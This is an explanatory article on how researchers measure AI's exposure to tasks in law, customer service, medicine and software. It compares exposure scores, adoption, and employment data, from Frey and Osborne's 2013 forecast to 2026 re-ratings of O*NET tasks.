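# How fast AI is automating work in law, customer service, medicine and software: what task-exposure studies can and cannot predict

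## Tasks, exposure, adoption and displacement

Task-exposure studies estimate how much of the work in each occupation artificial intelligence (AI) could do or speed up. Most recent ones concern generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT or Claude that produce text, computer code or images on request. Researchers break each occupation into tasks, the separate activities its workers carry out. They judge whether AI could take over or shorten each task, then combine the judgements into a score for the occupation. For the United States, they usually take the tasks from O*NET, the government's database of occupations.

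### One occupation and its tasks

Paralegals, who help lawyers prepare cases and documents, held about 376,200 jobs in the United States in 2024. O*NET OnLine's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* entry lists 14 tasks. Five are mostly reading and writing: preparing affidavits and correspondence, drafting and reviewing documents such as briefs and contracts, investigating the facts and law of a case, analysing statutes and past decisions, and summarising records. Most of the others depend on people, places or objects, such as meeting clients, calling on witnesses to testify, filing pleadings with court clerks, directing the delivery of subpoenas, organising exhibits for trial, and appraising property for estate planning. Paralegals also manage lawyers' calendars, keep the law library up to date, and help with property sales and disputes between parties.

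A language model, the program that produces text in a system like ChatGPT, can draft a contract or summarise a file of medical records, but it cannot walk through a house and inventory the furniture. Nearly every occupation includes both kinds of task, so researchers score tasks rather than job titles.

The task lists have limits that affect every exposure score. The full file, O*NET's *Task Statements*, has 18,796 entries and marks each as core or supplemental. A task is core if at least 67% of the people surveyed call it relevant to the occupation and its average importance rating is 3 or higher. The file doesn't record how many hours workers spend on each task. Five tasks out of 14 might fill most of one paralegal's week and a small part of another's, so "36% of tasks" can be very different from "36% of the work". Some researchers add their own time estimates to deal with this.

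### Four separate questions

The question of whether AI is replacing paralegals combines four others: whether AI could do a paralegal's tasks, whether people use it for those tasks, how many employers have adopted it, and whether paralegal jobs have been lost because of it. Each has its own measure, and one measure can be high while another is low.

Theoretical exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for studies of generative AI. It classed a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time the task takes with no loss of quality. Its main measure, the beta score, gives half credit to tasks that need the extra software. On that measure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least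 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not separate tools that help workers from tools that replace them, and they did not predict when employers would adopt either. They also acknowledged that a task list may leave out skills that competent workers use without naming them.

Observed exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks for which researchers see people using AI at work, with automated use counted more heavily. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built such a measure from records of how people use Claude. Eloundou and colleagues rate the task of authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies as fully exposed. The Anthropic researchers agree that a language model could speed up this task, but they had not seen Claude doing it. Legal limits, the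 need for particular software and the need for a person to check the result can all hold back use. Because the measure relies on Claude's records, it also misses work that pharmacists, paralegals and others do with another company's AI.

Adoption is the share of firms or workers that use AI for work, regardless of how much they use it. A law firm where one associate summarises a transcript with AI once a month counts as an adopter, and so does a firm that runs every document in every lawsuit through AI before a person opens it. Both firms would give the same answer to a yes-or-no survey question, so adoption can climb quickly while the amount of work that AI does stays small.

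Displacement means workers losing or leaving their jobs because AI does the work, whether or not they soon find others. Employment statistics count workers but don't show why the number changes. For paralegals, even the count is ambiguous. FRED's *Employed full time* series, which comes from a government household survey, has 388,000 full-time paralegals in 2022 and 378,000 in 2025, a fall of 10,000 in the years after ChatGPT appeared. But the series rose by 43,000 in 2018 and fell by 49,000 in 2019, years before ChatGPT, so a change of 10,000 is well within its ordinary swings.

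The wider legal sector has kept growing. Reuters, as quoted by TaxProf Blog (2026), put US legal employment at 1,237,200 in May 2026, up 7.6% in five years, and inferred that rapid adoption of legal AI tools had not yet affected staffing. Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October* reported a further 2,400 jobs in a single month that autumn. High theoretical exposure, fast adoption and record employment can evidently coexist, at least for a time. The sector total could still hide losses among paralegals if firms were adding lawyers.

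Headlines often link what AI could do directly to job losses, skipping whether and how employers use it. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed* (2026) covered 18 occupations, totaling about 10 million jobs, that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed to AI. Their combined employment fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while overall employment rose by 0.8%. The gap is real, and it would be wider without medical secretaries, a fast-growing occupation in the group. Some of the occupations, including customer service representatives, lost many jobs. But the comparison uses only a measure of what AI could do and employment counts. Without data on whether employers in those occupations were using AI, or for what, it cannot establish that AI caused the fall.

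When the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own exposure categories in August 2026, it warned that "Exposure does not imply job loss, productivity gains, automation probability, or wage effects." TechInformed reported that customer service representatives and web developers are both in the top exposure category, yet the agency expects employment by 2035 to fall by 5% for customer service representatives and grow by nearly 4% for web developers.

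### Substitution, complementary use and demand

Two occupations with similar exposure scores can have different outcomes because AI can be used for the same task in different ways. In automation, which economists also call substitution, AI does the task in place of a person. In complementary use, AI helps a person who still does it. For example, summarizing a client's medical records is automated if software reads them and sends the summary straight to the lawyer. The use is complementary if a paralegal writes the summary and asks the software to look for dates she has missed. The task has the same theoretical exposure in both cases.

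Whether AI automates a task or assists the worker doing it does not by itself determine whether jobs are lost. A paralegal who works faster with AI's help needs fewer hours for each case, so the effect on employment depends on how many more cases come in.

If AI cuts the labour in each case by 20%, employment holds only if the number of cases rises by 25%. For example, a firm that handles 1,000 cases a year at ten paralegal hours each needs 10,000 hours of work. If each case takes eight hours instead, the same caseload needs only 8,000 hours, and the firm must handle 1,250 cases to keep all its paralegals busy. In general, if labour per case falls by a share *s*, the number of cases has to rise by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep employment constant. A 10% saving requires 11% more cases, a 50% saving requires twice as many, and an 80% saving requires five times as many.

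Whether the firm gets the extra cases depends largely on price. The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price. If a 10% price cut brings in 15% more business, the elasticity is −1.5, or 1.5 with the sign dropped. If paralegal time were the firm's only cost and the firm passed the whole saving on to clients, prices would fall by 20%, and a 25% rise in cases would require an elasticity of 1.25, which is plausible for some services. More realistically, if paralegal time makes up 30% of the bill, the same saving lowers the price by only 6%, and a 25% rise in cases would require an elasticity above 4. Unless AI also cuts the cost of the lawyers' time or improves the service, demand is unlikely to rise enough to keep the paralegals' hours from falling.

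In *The AI jobs transition framework*, an OpenAI report, Richmond (2026) applied this reasoning to more than 900 US occupations. The estimated elasticities ran from near zero for firefighters to under 2 for the most responsive occupations, such as software developers and graphic designers. These figures are rough because Richmond asked a language model how demand would respond to a price cut instead of using records of what customers bought. Richmond also asked whether each occupation needs a human for legal, personal or physical reasons. Court reporters rank near the top on some exposure measures, but most jurisdictions still require a person to certify the transcript.

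These considerations split the highly exposed occupations into groups with different prospects. Richmond estimated that 18% of US jobs were at relatively high short-term risk of automation, 24% were in occupations that will keep people but may need fewer of them, and 12% were in occupations that might grow because of AI. The remaining 46% faced less immediate change. Lawyers are an example of the second group. Somebody has to answer for the advice and appear in court, but the profession can still shrink if each lawyer can handle far more work and cheaper advice attracts few new clients. The economist Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that even fully automating a task can lead to more hiring and higher pay in an occupation, or to layoffs, depending partly on how consumers respond.

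### Shrinking without layoffs

An occupation's size depends on hiring and on separations, meaning people leaving jobs. Separations include layoffs, but people also retire, change careers and go back to school. An occupation stays the same size only if employers keep replacing the people who leave.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* profile has about 39,300 projected openings a year from 2024 to 2034 in an occupation of 376,200. The Bureau expects the occupation to add only 600 jobs over the decade, so almost all the openings replace the roughly one in ten paralegals who leave for another occupation or stop working each year.

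If employers filled only three out of every four of those openings, the occupation would shrink by about 2.6% a year. After ten years it would have lost 23% of its jobs, falling to around 289,000, without any dismissals. If employers stopped hiring paralegals altogether, the occupation would shrink by 20% in only about two years. These estimates assume that people keep leaving at the usual rate, but paralegals who see few openings elsewhere may stay put. Even so, turnover alone could shrink an occupation quickly as well as slowly.

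Nobody in the example is displaced, in the sense of losing a job to AI. The loss falls on people who would otherwise have become paralegals, and they are hard to find in the statistics. As the Anthropic researchers point out, many young people looking for a first job have no previous occupation for a survey to record, and some leave the labour force instead of appearing as unemployed. They therefore tracked how often young workers start new jobs as well as how many are out of work, and found tentative signs of slower hiring in exposed occupations. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) also says that some effects may appear in hiring, entry-level openings or wages before they appear in layoffs.

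The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reported an analysis in which paralegal vacancies had fallen by more than 60% since 2023 while the number of qualified solicitors kept growing. The magazine serves the recruitment trade, and employers cut vacancies for many reasons besides AI. Its figures also concern solicitors, so they are not directly comparable with the American totals. Still, a fall in vacancies that large could come before any visible fall in employment.

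### Scores without dates

Exposure scores don't take time into account. A score for paralegals would be the same whether law firms handed over the exposed tasks next year or in 2050. Forecasters add dates when they use the scores. Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, for instance, used exposure scores to identify the occupations that generative AI was most likely to affect, in research on changes over the next ten years. The ten-year period came from the agency's projection programme, which always looks a decade ahead. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) cover 2025 to 2035 and are based on the view that technology tends to change occupations gradually.

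Exposure scores do not indicate when tasks will be automated, yet many forecasts based on them specify a decade. We need to explain where that decade comes from and whether the record of use, adoption and employment in software, customer service, law and medicine supports it or suggests faster or slower change.

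## The 2013 forecast that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk

Researchers were putting timelines on exposure scores long before ChatGPT. In the best-known example, *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of US employment in occupations at high risk of computerisation over the next decade or two. Frey, an economist, and Osborne, an engineer, both at Oxford, had in mind pattern-recognition software, driverless vehicles and mobile robots. The first decade ended in 2023, so their forecast can now be compared with what happened.

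### From 70 hand labels to 702 scores

Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations by hand. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each occupation's O*NET description and gave it a 1 if the best equipment of the day, given enough data, could do every task in the job, and a 0 if not. Cashiers, accountants and paralegals got a 1, while lawyers, physicians and clergy got a 0. The researchers labelled only occupations they felt sure about, which left 632 unlabelled.

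"The Future of Employment," by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, identifies three obstacles to automating a job: handling objects in cluttered or cramped places, creative work, and dealing with people. O*NET rates every occupation on abilities and conditions like these. The paper uses only nine of its ratings, including finger dexterity, originality, negotiation, and assisting and caring for others.

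They then trained a classifier, a statistical program that looks for the pattern linking the nine ratings to the labels and applies it to all 702 occupations. It gives each occupation a hidden score *f* and converts that into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 50%. Paralegals scored 94%, which corresponds to an *f* of about 2.75, and lawyers scored 3.5%, an *f* of about −3.3. The classifier, a Gaussian process, can fit nonlinear relationships, so dexterity, for example, might matter only above a certain level. For an occupation unlike any of the 70 labelled ones, *f* moves towards 0 and the probability towards 50%. A score near the middle can therefore mean either that the risk is middling or that the 70 labels held little information about that job.

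Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This measured only how well the classifier reproduced the labels Frey and Osborne had assigned. They had no outcomes to test against because, as they noted, nobody can tell whether an occupation is truly automatable until someone has automated it.

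In the last step, Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability of automation was above 70%, and counted every worker in it. The 702 occupations covered 138 million jobs, so 47% is about 65 million. The total depends heavily on the cut-off. It includes all bartenders, at 77%, but no maids or housekeeping cleaners, at 69%. These percentages also differ from theoretical exposure, which is a share of tasks. A figure of 94% is the model's probability that the whole job belongs with those labelled 1, meaning automatable.

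The forecast was much less precise about timing than about the share of jobs at risk. Frey and Osborne described high-risk occupations as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They declined to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, because that would depend on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, none of which their model included. Yet they also suggested reading the probability scale as "a rough timeline", with the highest-scoring occupations automated first.

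### Law, medicine, customer service and software

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation | Hand label |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | 0.42% | 0 |
| Lawyers | 3.5% | 0 |
| Software developers, applications | 4.2% | none |
| Software developers, systems software | 13% | none |
| Computer programmers | 48% | none |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | none |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 94% | 1 |

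Three of the four most extreme scores are for occupations that were labelled by hand, so they largely reflect the labellers' own judgments. In law, Frey and Osborne reasoned that computers were already replacing paralegals, while lawyers relied on creative and social skills. They therefore expected automated legal research to help lawyers in the medium term. The score for physicians also covered radiologists. Three years later, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that software would soon outperform radiologists.

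Programmers and customer service representatives had no label, and both scored close to the classifier's 50% default, so it is hard to know how informative their scores are. The gap between programmers and application developers is odder, since both write code. The model uses only the nine ratings, so the difference must come from how O*NET rates the two occupations on things like originality and negotiation.

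Frey and Osborne treated their own labels as fallible, so their classifier could give an occupation a probability of automation that contradicted its label. They labeled waiters 0 (not automatable), but the classifier gave them 94%, the same as paralegals. Judicial law clerks got 41% despite a label of 1 (automatable).

### The reply: 9 percent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. Bookkeeping clerks had an estimated automation risk of 98% in the 2013 forecast, but only 24% of them could do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had an estimated risk of 92%, but only 4% could do their job without either.

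They used an international survey that asks individual workers what they do on the job. They assigned the 2013 scores to the American respondents, estimated how those scores varied with people's tasks, education and other characteristics, and used the result to predict a new score for each person. Only 9% of American workers scored 70% or more. When they gave the same respondents the occupation-level scores instead, most jobs scored either very high or very low, as in 2013. The average across 21 countries was also 9%. They found 12% for Germany, where an earlier study had reached 59% by applying the American scores to each occupation. In 2018 another OECD paper, by Nedelkoska and Quintini, put the share at about 14% across 32 countries, GeekWire reported.

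The 9% estimate is not independent of the 47% estimate, because it starts from the 2013 scores, which depend on the 70 labels. The two studies also disagree less about how automatable work is than these figures suggest. Scoring people by their tasks moved the very high and very low scores towards the middle, and a job that falls from 75% to 65% drops below the cut-off and is no longer counted, even though its estimated risk has barely changed.

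Arntz and colleagues also argued that neither number was a forecast of job losses, because firms adopt new technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks when machines arrive, and the technology creates demand for labour elsewhere.

### What happened to the occupations

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, checks the 2013 forecast directly. Broady, Dunson and Barr began with 80 occupations from an earlier study of 200,000 conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. These were the 40 where Copilot seemed most applicable to the work and the 40 where it seemed least applicable. They could match 70 of the 80 to the 2013 scores and follow them from 2019 to 2024.

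| Risk group in 2013 | Occupations | Average change in employment | Average change in annual wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate (30% to 70%) | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | +8% | +22% |

The low-risk group grew and the other two shrank, as the forecast implied. But the averages are sensitive to single occupations because each one counts equally, so dredge operators weigh as much as customer service representatives. The number of fashion models, who had a risk score of 98%, rose by 131%. Without them, the high-risk group's average loss doubles to about 6%, the same as the moderate group's. Chicago Fed slides on the same research include three more occupations, for a total of 73. All three are low risk, and they cut that group's growth from 8% to 1.9%. One of them combines surgical assistants with physician assistants and fell by 79%, more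 likely because occupational codes changed than because that many people left the work.

Customer service representatives are the only occupation from the earlier table in the sample. Their employment fell by 7% and their pay rose by 22%, in years of high inflation. Paralegals are not in the sample, but the size of their occupation in 2024 is hard to reconcile with reading their 94% probability as a timeline. The comparison includes the pandemic. It also starts in 2019, because the government changed its occupational codes, so it misses the first years after the forecast.

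*Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (Handel, 2022), an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reported little evidence of dramatic trends in the occupations considered most vulnerable. Employment rose between 2008 and 2018 in many of the 11 occupations Handel looked at, according to the summary in *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*.

### The same exercise for offshoring

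Frey and Osborne built on earlier research about offshoring, the movement of work to other countries. The most influential estimate came from *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?* by the economist Alan Blinder (2009), which ranked 817 occupations by whether the work had to happen in a particular place and whether it needed face-to-face contact. Programmers and data entry keyers scored 100, the maximum, and lawyers scored 25 or below. Blinder acknowledged that his ranking was subjective, but he thought the results of an earlier mechanical ranking by another economist, which rated lawyers 96% tradable and data entry keyers 7%, were plainly wrong.

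On this basis, 22% to 29% of US jobs were potentially offshorable. This measurement held up well when Blinder and Krueger (2013) surveyed households for *Alternative measures of offshorability*. They classified the answers in several ways and got roughly 25% each time. They also found that offshorability had no systematic effect on wages or the chance of a layoff.

A decade after the first version of the ranking, Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched the scores for 414 occupations to census data on employment. The scores had no relationship with job growth in any of several statistical models, but occupations with higher scores had larger increases in the share of people working from home. Of 26 occupations in the most offshorable category, 15 had gained jobs and 11 had lost them, for a combined loss of fewer than 200,000, according to a newspaper report quoted in Marginal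 Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019).

So the ranking had correctly picked out jobs that people could do from anywhere, and American employers mostly responded by letting Americans do them from home. Ozimek relied partly on data from Upwork, a freelancing marketplace with an interest in remote work, but the test of job growth uses census figures. That test can't show how fast these occupations would have grown without offshoring. Demand for software was rising throughout, so many programming jobs could have moved abroad while the American total still went up.

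Blinder had said from the start that only a fraction of offshorable jobs would move abroad. His estimate also came with a warning that tens of millions more Americans would come to feel the job insecurity of factory workers, and that warning got more attention.

### Which jobs, and when

The 2013 ranking had some clear successes. Telemarketing jobs, rated at 99% risk, fell 51% between 2019 and 2024, and switchboard operator jobs, rated at 96%, fell 47%. But Frey and Osborne listed telephone operators among the workers whom computers had been replacing for decades, so anyone extending the old trend would have picked similar jobs. Past trends are hard to improve on as a forecast. Researchers at Anthropic note that even the government's occupational projections have added little predictive value beyond extending past growth in a straight line.

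Frey and Osborne expected automation to come first in transport, logistics, office and factory work, and then to slow until engineers overcame the obstacles in creative and social work. But the number of industrial truck and tractor operators, whose risk they put at 93%, grew by 28% between 2019 and 2024, and generative AI arrived first in the creative and social work they expected to be automated last. In the Chicago sample, Copilot scores average 0.29 for the occupations they rated low-risk and 0.17 for those they rated high-risk. Writers, with a 3.8% risk in 2013, have a Copilot score of 0.45, and roofers, with a 90% risk, have 0.01. Copilot handles text, so its scores don't measure what robots can do, and robots may yet automate roofing. But any ranking of occupations by risk depends on a guess about which technology comes next, and Frey and Osborne's guess was out of date within ten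 years.

The forecast's time frame has less support than its ranking of occupations. Blinder had already written of "some unspecified number of years into the future, perhaps a decade or two", and the 2013 wording is nearly identical. The 2013 forecast seems to have taken the phrase from Blinder along with the method. Neither calculation could have produced a time frame, since neither includes time. Arntz and colleagues, summarising the forecast they were criticising, dropped the "perhaps" and the "unspecified" and described jobs that computers could perform "within the next 10 to 20 years".

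Even the slow end of that range, twenty years, implies faster job losses than almost any occupation has had. If automating an occupation means eliminating nine-tenths of its jobs, employment would have to fall by about 11% a year over twenty years, or about 21% a year over ten. Of the 36 high-risk occupations in the Chicago sample, only telemarketers and switchboard operators shrank by at least 11% a year between 2019 and 2024.

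Office jobs high on the 2013 list could still decline steeply before the forecast's second decade ends in 2033. If language models cause that decline, they will be at least as well suited to the work of writers and editors, whom Frey and Osborne ranked near the bottom for risk.

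## How researchers score which tasks AI could do

Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand and used a classifier to label the rest. Ten years later, in *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues rated individual tasks instead, covering 19,265 of them in 1,016 occupations. Their beta score is now the usual starting point for research on AI and jobs. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) criticises the ratings but describes them as an empirical foundation of the debate about the future of work.

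### The half-the-time test

Raters judged whether AI could halve the time a task takes at equal quality. They imagined a worker of average skill with a laptop, the usual software and access to OpenAI's most powerful language model. They counted quality as equal if whoever received the work would not notice, or would not care, that a model had helped.

A task had no exposure if the model saved less than half the time, made the result worse, or could not replace the extensive in-person contact the task required. It had direct exposure if a chat window like ChatGPT's was enough, for example to draft text, write code, translate, or summarise a document of moderate length. It had exposure with software if the model alone was not enough but a rater could easily imagine a program built on it that would halve the time. Raters marked tasks that needed image tools separately, but Eloundou and colleagues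 merged them into this last class.

The written instructions included examples from customer service, law and medicine, all in the software class. One program suggests replies to customer service agents during a conversation, and another gathers earlier cases and drafts legal research memos. In the medical example, an allergist prescribes antihistamines. The model could suggest diagnoses and write the prescription and notes, but a person still had to make the final decision. The need for a doctor's judgement lowered the rating, but not to zero.

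Eloundou and colleagues admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters found it easy to apply, and set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. The threshold discards information, because a task that AI shortens by 45% counts as unexposed, while one it shortens by 50% scores the same as one it finishes in seconds.

### People and GPT-4 as raters

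One of the two sets of ratings came from people, both the researchers themselves and annotators who had already reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They mostly rated O*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are broader than tasks, and the researchers carried those ratings over to the tasks. This caused some errors. For example, O*NET attaches the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" both to casino cage workers, who cash cheques in person, and to online merchants, who email confirmations. The raters usually didn't know which occupations an activity belonged to, and they knew language models better than they knew most of the jobs.

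GPT-4 rated every pairing of a task with its occupation. The researchers had adjusted its prompt to bring its answers closer to a sample of human labels, so some of the agreement between GPT-4's ratings and the human labels came from that adjustment.

People and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of tasks when judging whether the model alone could speed up the task. But both rated only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters who each picked that many at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was 0.22. When judging whether a task had any exposure, with or without extra software, they agreed on 82% of tasks, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. People and GPT-4 therefore broadly agreed about which tasks language models might eventually affect, but only weakly about which tasks the 2023 model could speed up by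 itself.

Disagreements tended to involve tasks that would require many people to change their habits, such as negotiations, and tasks where rules or custom call for human judgement or empathy, such as counselling. Law and medicine include many tasks of both kinds.

### Three ways to add up the ratings

Suppose an occupation has ten tasks, of which four are directly exposed, four are exposed with software and two are not exposed. Eloundou and colleagues combine such ratings in three ways:

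| Score | Credit for tasks that need software | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | none | 4 / 10 | 0.4 |
| Beta | half | (4 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 | 0.6 |
| Zeta | full | (4 + 4) / 10 | 0.8 |

The half credit in the beta score stands for the extra investment that software requires, which nobody measured. For most results, the researchers also gave O*NET's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones. If the four directly exposed tasks in the example were supplemental and the other six core, the three scores would fall to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

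Alpha and zeta are shares of tasks, but beta counts each task that needs additional software as half, so it is easy to misread as a percentage of tasks. An occupation scores 0.5 if all ten of its tasks need additional software, or if five are directly exposed and five are not exposed at all. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) averages the same 0, 0.5 and 1 ratings and treats the result as the share of tasks "exposed to LLM automation".

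### What the scores showed

The earlier headline figure of 19% of workers with more than half their tasks exposed uses the beta score. On the human ratings, alpha gives 3% and zeta 49%. In the version *Science* published in 2024, the two extremes were 1.8% and just over 46% of jobs. Nearly all the exposure depended on software that companies had barely begun to build in early 2023.

Exposure rose with pay and education. The average beta score from human ratings was 0.10 for occupations that require no formal credential and 0.47 for those that require a bachelor's degree. Thirty-four occupations, including stonemasons and dishwashers, had no exposed tasks. Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations with higher risk in Frey and Osborne's forecast tended to have slightly lower exposure to language models, after accounting for wages and other measures.

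Of the four fields, software and customer service scored highest. Programming was the skill most strongly associated with exposure. Anthropic researchers weighted the same ratings by working time and put theoretical exposure at 94% in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative support, which includes customer service representatives. These percentages appear to give full weight to tasks that need software, so they are not directly comparable with beta scores. Using GPT-4's ratings, legal occupations had an average beta score of 0.49, with paralegals at 0.53, and general paediatricians scored 0.48.

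The rankings of individual occupations depend on the rater. The five occupations with the highest beta scores from human raters were survey researchers, writers, interpreters, public relations specialists and animal scientists. The five with the highest scores from GPT-4 were mathematicians, blockchain engineers, court reporters, proofreaders and correspondence clerks.

Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when AI would automate tasks, and their ratings can't be used to do so. Direct exposure describes a model that already existed, but exposure with software includes products that nobody had built, however long they might take to build.

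### Abilities instead of tasks

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built their AI Occupational Exposure index, published in 2021, by linking what AI systems can do to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. They then scored each occupation by how much it relies on those abilities. Like Frey and Osborne, they worked from O*NET's ratings of whole occupations. They did not rate individual tasks or estimate time saved, so the index can rank occupations but cannot show what share of the work AI could speed up. In an earlier version that Eloundou and colleagues used for comparison, scores ran from 1.42 to 6.54.

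The ten-year research described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment* used exposure scores first from Felten, Raj and Seamans and later from Eloundou and colleagues. The two approaches produce similar rankings overall. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the ability-based index of Felten, Raj and Seamans and a measure of exposure to language models, so the two measures share about 70% of their variation. Eloundou and colleagues had found almost no relationship, but they used a stricter test of whether the ability-based index added anything after accounting for wages and several other exposure measures.

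The choice of index may matter little for questions about the whole labour market. The Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, reported in *AI and Jobs* (2025) that its employment findings were consistent across five exposure measures. The choice matters much more for questions about a single occupation, because existing indexes disagree substantially about which occupations are most exposed, as Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*.

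Most of these indexes start from American job descriptions. In 2025 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, published an index that, according to Mouchel and colleagues, extends the same task-by-task approach worldwide. For the British index in *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), language models rated 44 tasks separately within each of 25 occupational groups. They gave a probability for each exposure class instead of choosing one, so a borderline task did not have to count as fully exposed or unexposed.

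### Re-rating the tasks in 2026

The 2023 ratings are based on the models of early 2023. Raters had to assume that the model could take in only about 2,000 words and knew nothing from the past year unless someone supplied it. Summarising anything longer or looking up a current fact therefore needed extra software. Those limits disappeared long ago, and AI systems now browse the web and carry out long assignments by themselves. Yet many studies, including OpenAI's 2026 analysis of US jobs, still use the old ratings.

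Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi have rated the tasks again with newer models. Their first labels were unstable. When the model had only the task description and the rubric, raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, changed the label for more than 20% of tasks. The figure fell below 1.6% when the researchers also supplied evidence from news reports, research abstracts and information about working conditions. Stable labels can still be wrong, so five annotators, all authors or members of the research group, compared labels on 200 disputed tasks. In 70% of cases, the majority preferred the label based on evidence.

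Their larger study, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), appeared in November. Seven models rated 18,796 tasks, assuming the work would be done with an AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. Each model split a task into parts and based its label on the part that takes the most time. GPT-4 had rated 13.5% of tasks as directly exposed in 2023, and six of the seven new raters gave a higher figure. The share rated as needing software or image tools fell from 41% to between 12% and 24%.

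This makes the arbitrary half credit less important. The table shows how many US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 at different levels of credit for tasks that need software. The 2023 column uses GPT-4's ratings and different task weights, so its middle figure is higher than the 19% of workers that Eloundou and colleagues reported.

| Credit for tasks that need software | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings |
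|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The most generous count is 13 times the strictest with the 2023 ratings and about 3.5 times with the 2026 ratings. The counts still depend heavily on the method. When the same seven models rate tasks without the evidence, working conditions and step-by-step instructions, they put 69 million workers above 0.5 at half credit, instead of 39 million.

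Some occupations' scores changed a lot. The scores below come from a second version of the index, which weights the seven models so that their combined ratings better match how people use Claude.

| Occupation | 2023 beta score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |

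Legal occupations as a group rose from 0.49 to 0.60, while healthcare practitioners had one of the largest falls.

The paralegals' score probably rose because of real progress, since AI no longer needs special software to read long files and search for current law. The paediatricians' score fell even though AI didn't get worse at medicine. The new instructions give no credit to a task if most of its time goes on something AI can't speed up, such as examining a child, even if AI could write up the notes. Mouchel and colleagues changed the raters, the rubric and the prompt together, so the difference between the two columns doesn't measure AI progress. The new scores may also be too low, because the raters were fairly small models judging what much larger ones can do, and matching the ratings to Claude's records gave half the weight to the most cautious of them. No outside experts have checked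 the labels.

### Why a share of tasks is not a share of jobs

Even a perfect rating of every task would not show how many jobs AI will replace. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025) compared an exposure measure based on 16 types of task with official employment projections. Many of the most exposed occupations, including accountants, engineers and information security analysts, are projected to grow, while customer service representatives are projected to decline. Anthropic's researchers found no correlation between the beta score and the government's growth projections.

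Adding up task scores treats each task as separate, so losing half the tasks means losing half the job. Eloundou and colleagues noted that this may be wrong because some tasks depend on others. *O-Ring Automation* (2025), by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, bases its argument on that dependence. O-ring models are named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In an O-ring model of work, one badly done task can spoil the whole product, so the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others.

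Suppose a job has three tasks and a worker gets each one right 90% of the time. The whole job then succeeds 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If AI takes over two of the tasks and gets each right 99% of the time, the job's success rate rises to 88%. The worker's remaining task also becomes more valuable, because improving it by one percentage point now adds 0.98 points to the success rate instead of 0.81. If the worker uses the time saved to get that task right 97% of the time, the whole job succeeds 95% of the time. If AI instead took over just one task and got it right only 60% of the time, the job's success rate would drop to 49%, and the employer would do better to leave that task with the worker.

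According to Anthropic's researchers, this implies that employment effects might appear only once AI has reached all of a job's tasks to some degree. Exposure could then climb for years with little visible effect before employment suddenly drops. But this holds only if the remaining tasks have to stay with the same person. If a law firm can give ten paralegals' filing and client calls to three, it can cut jobs before AI can do every task.

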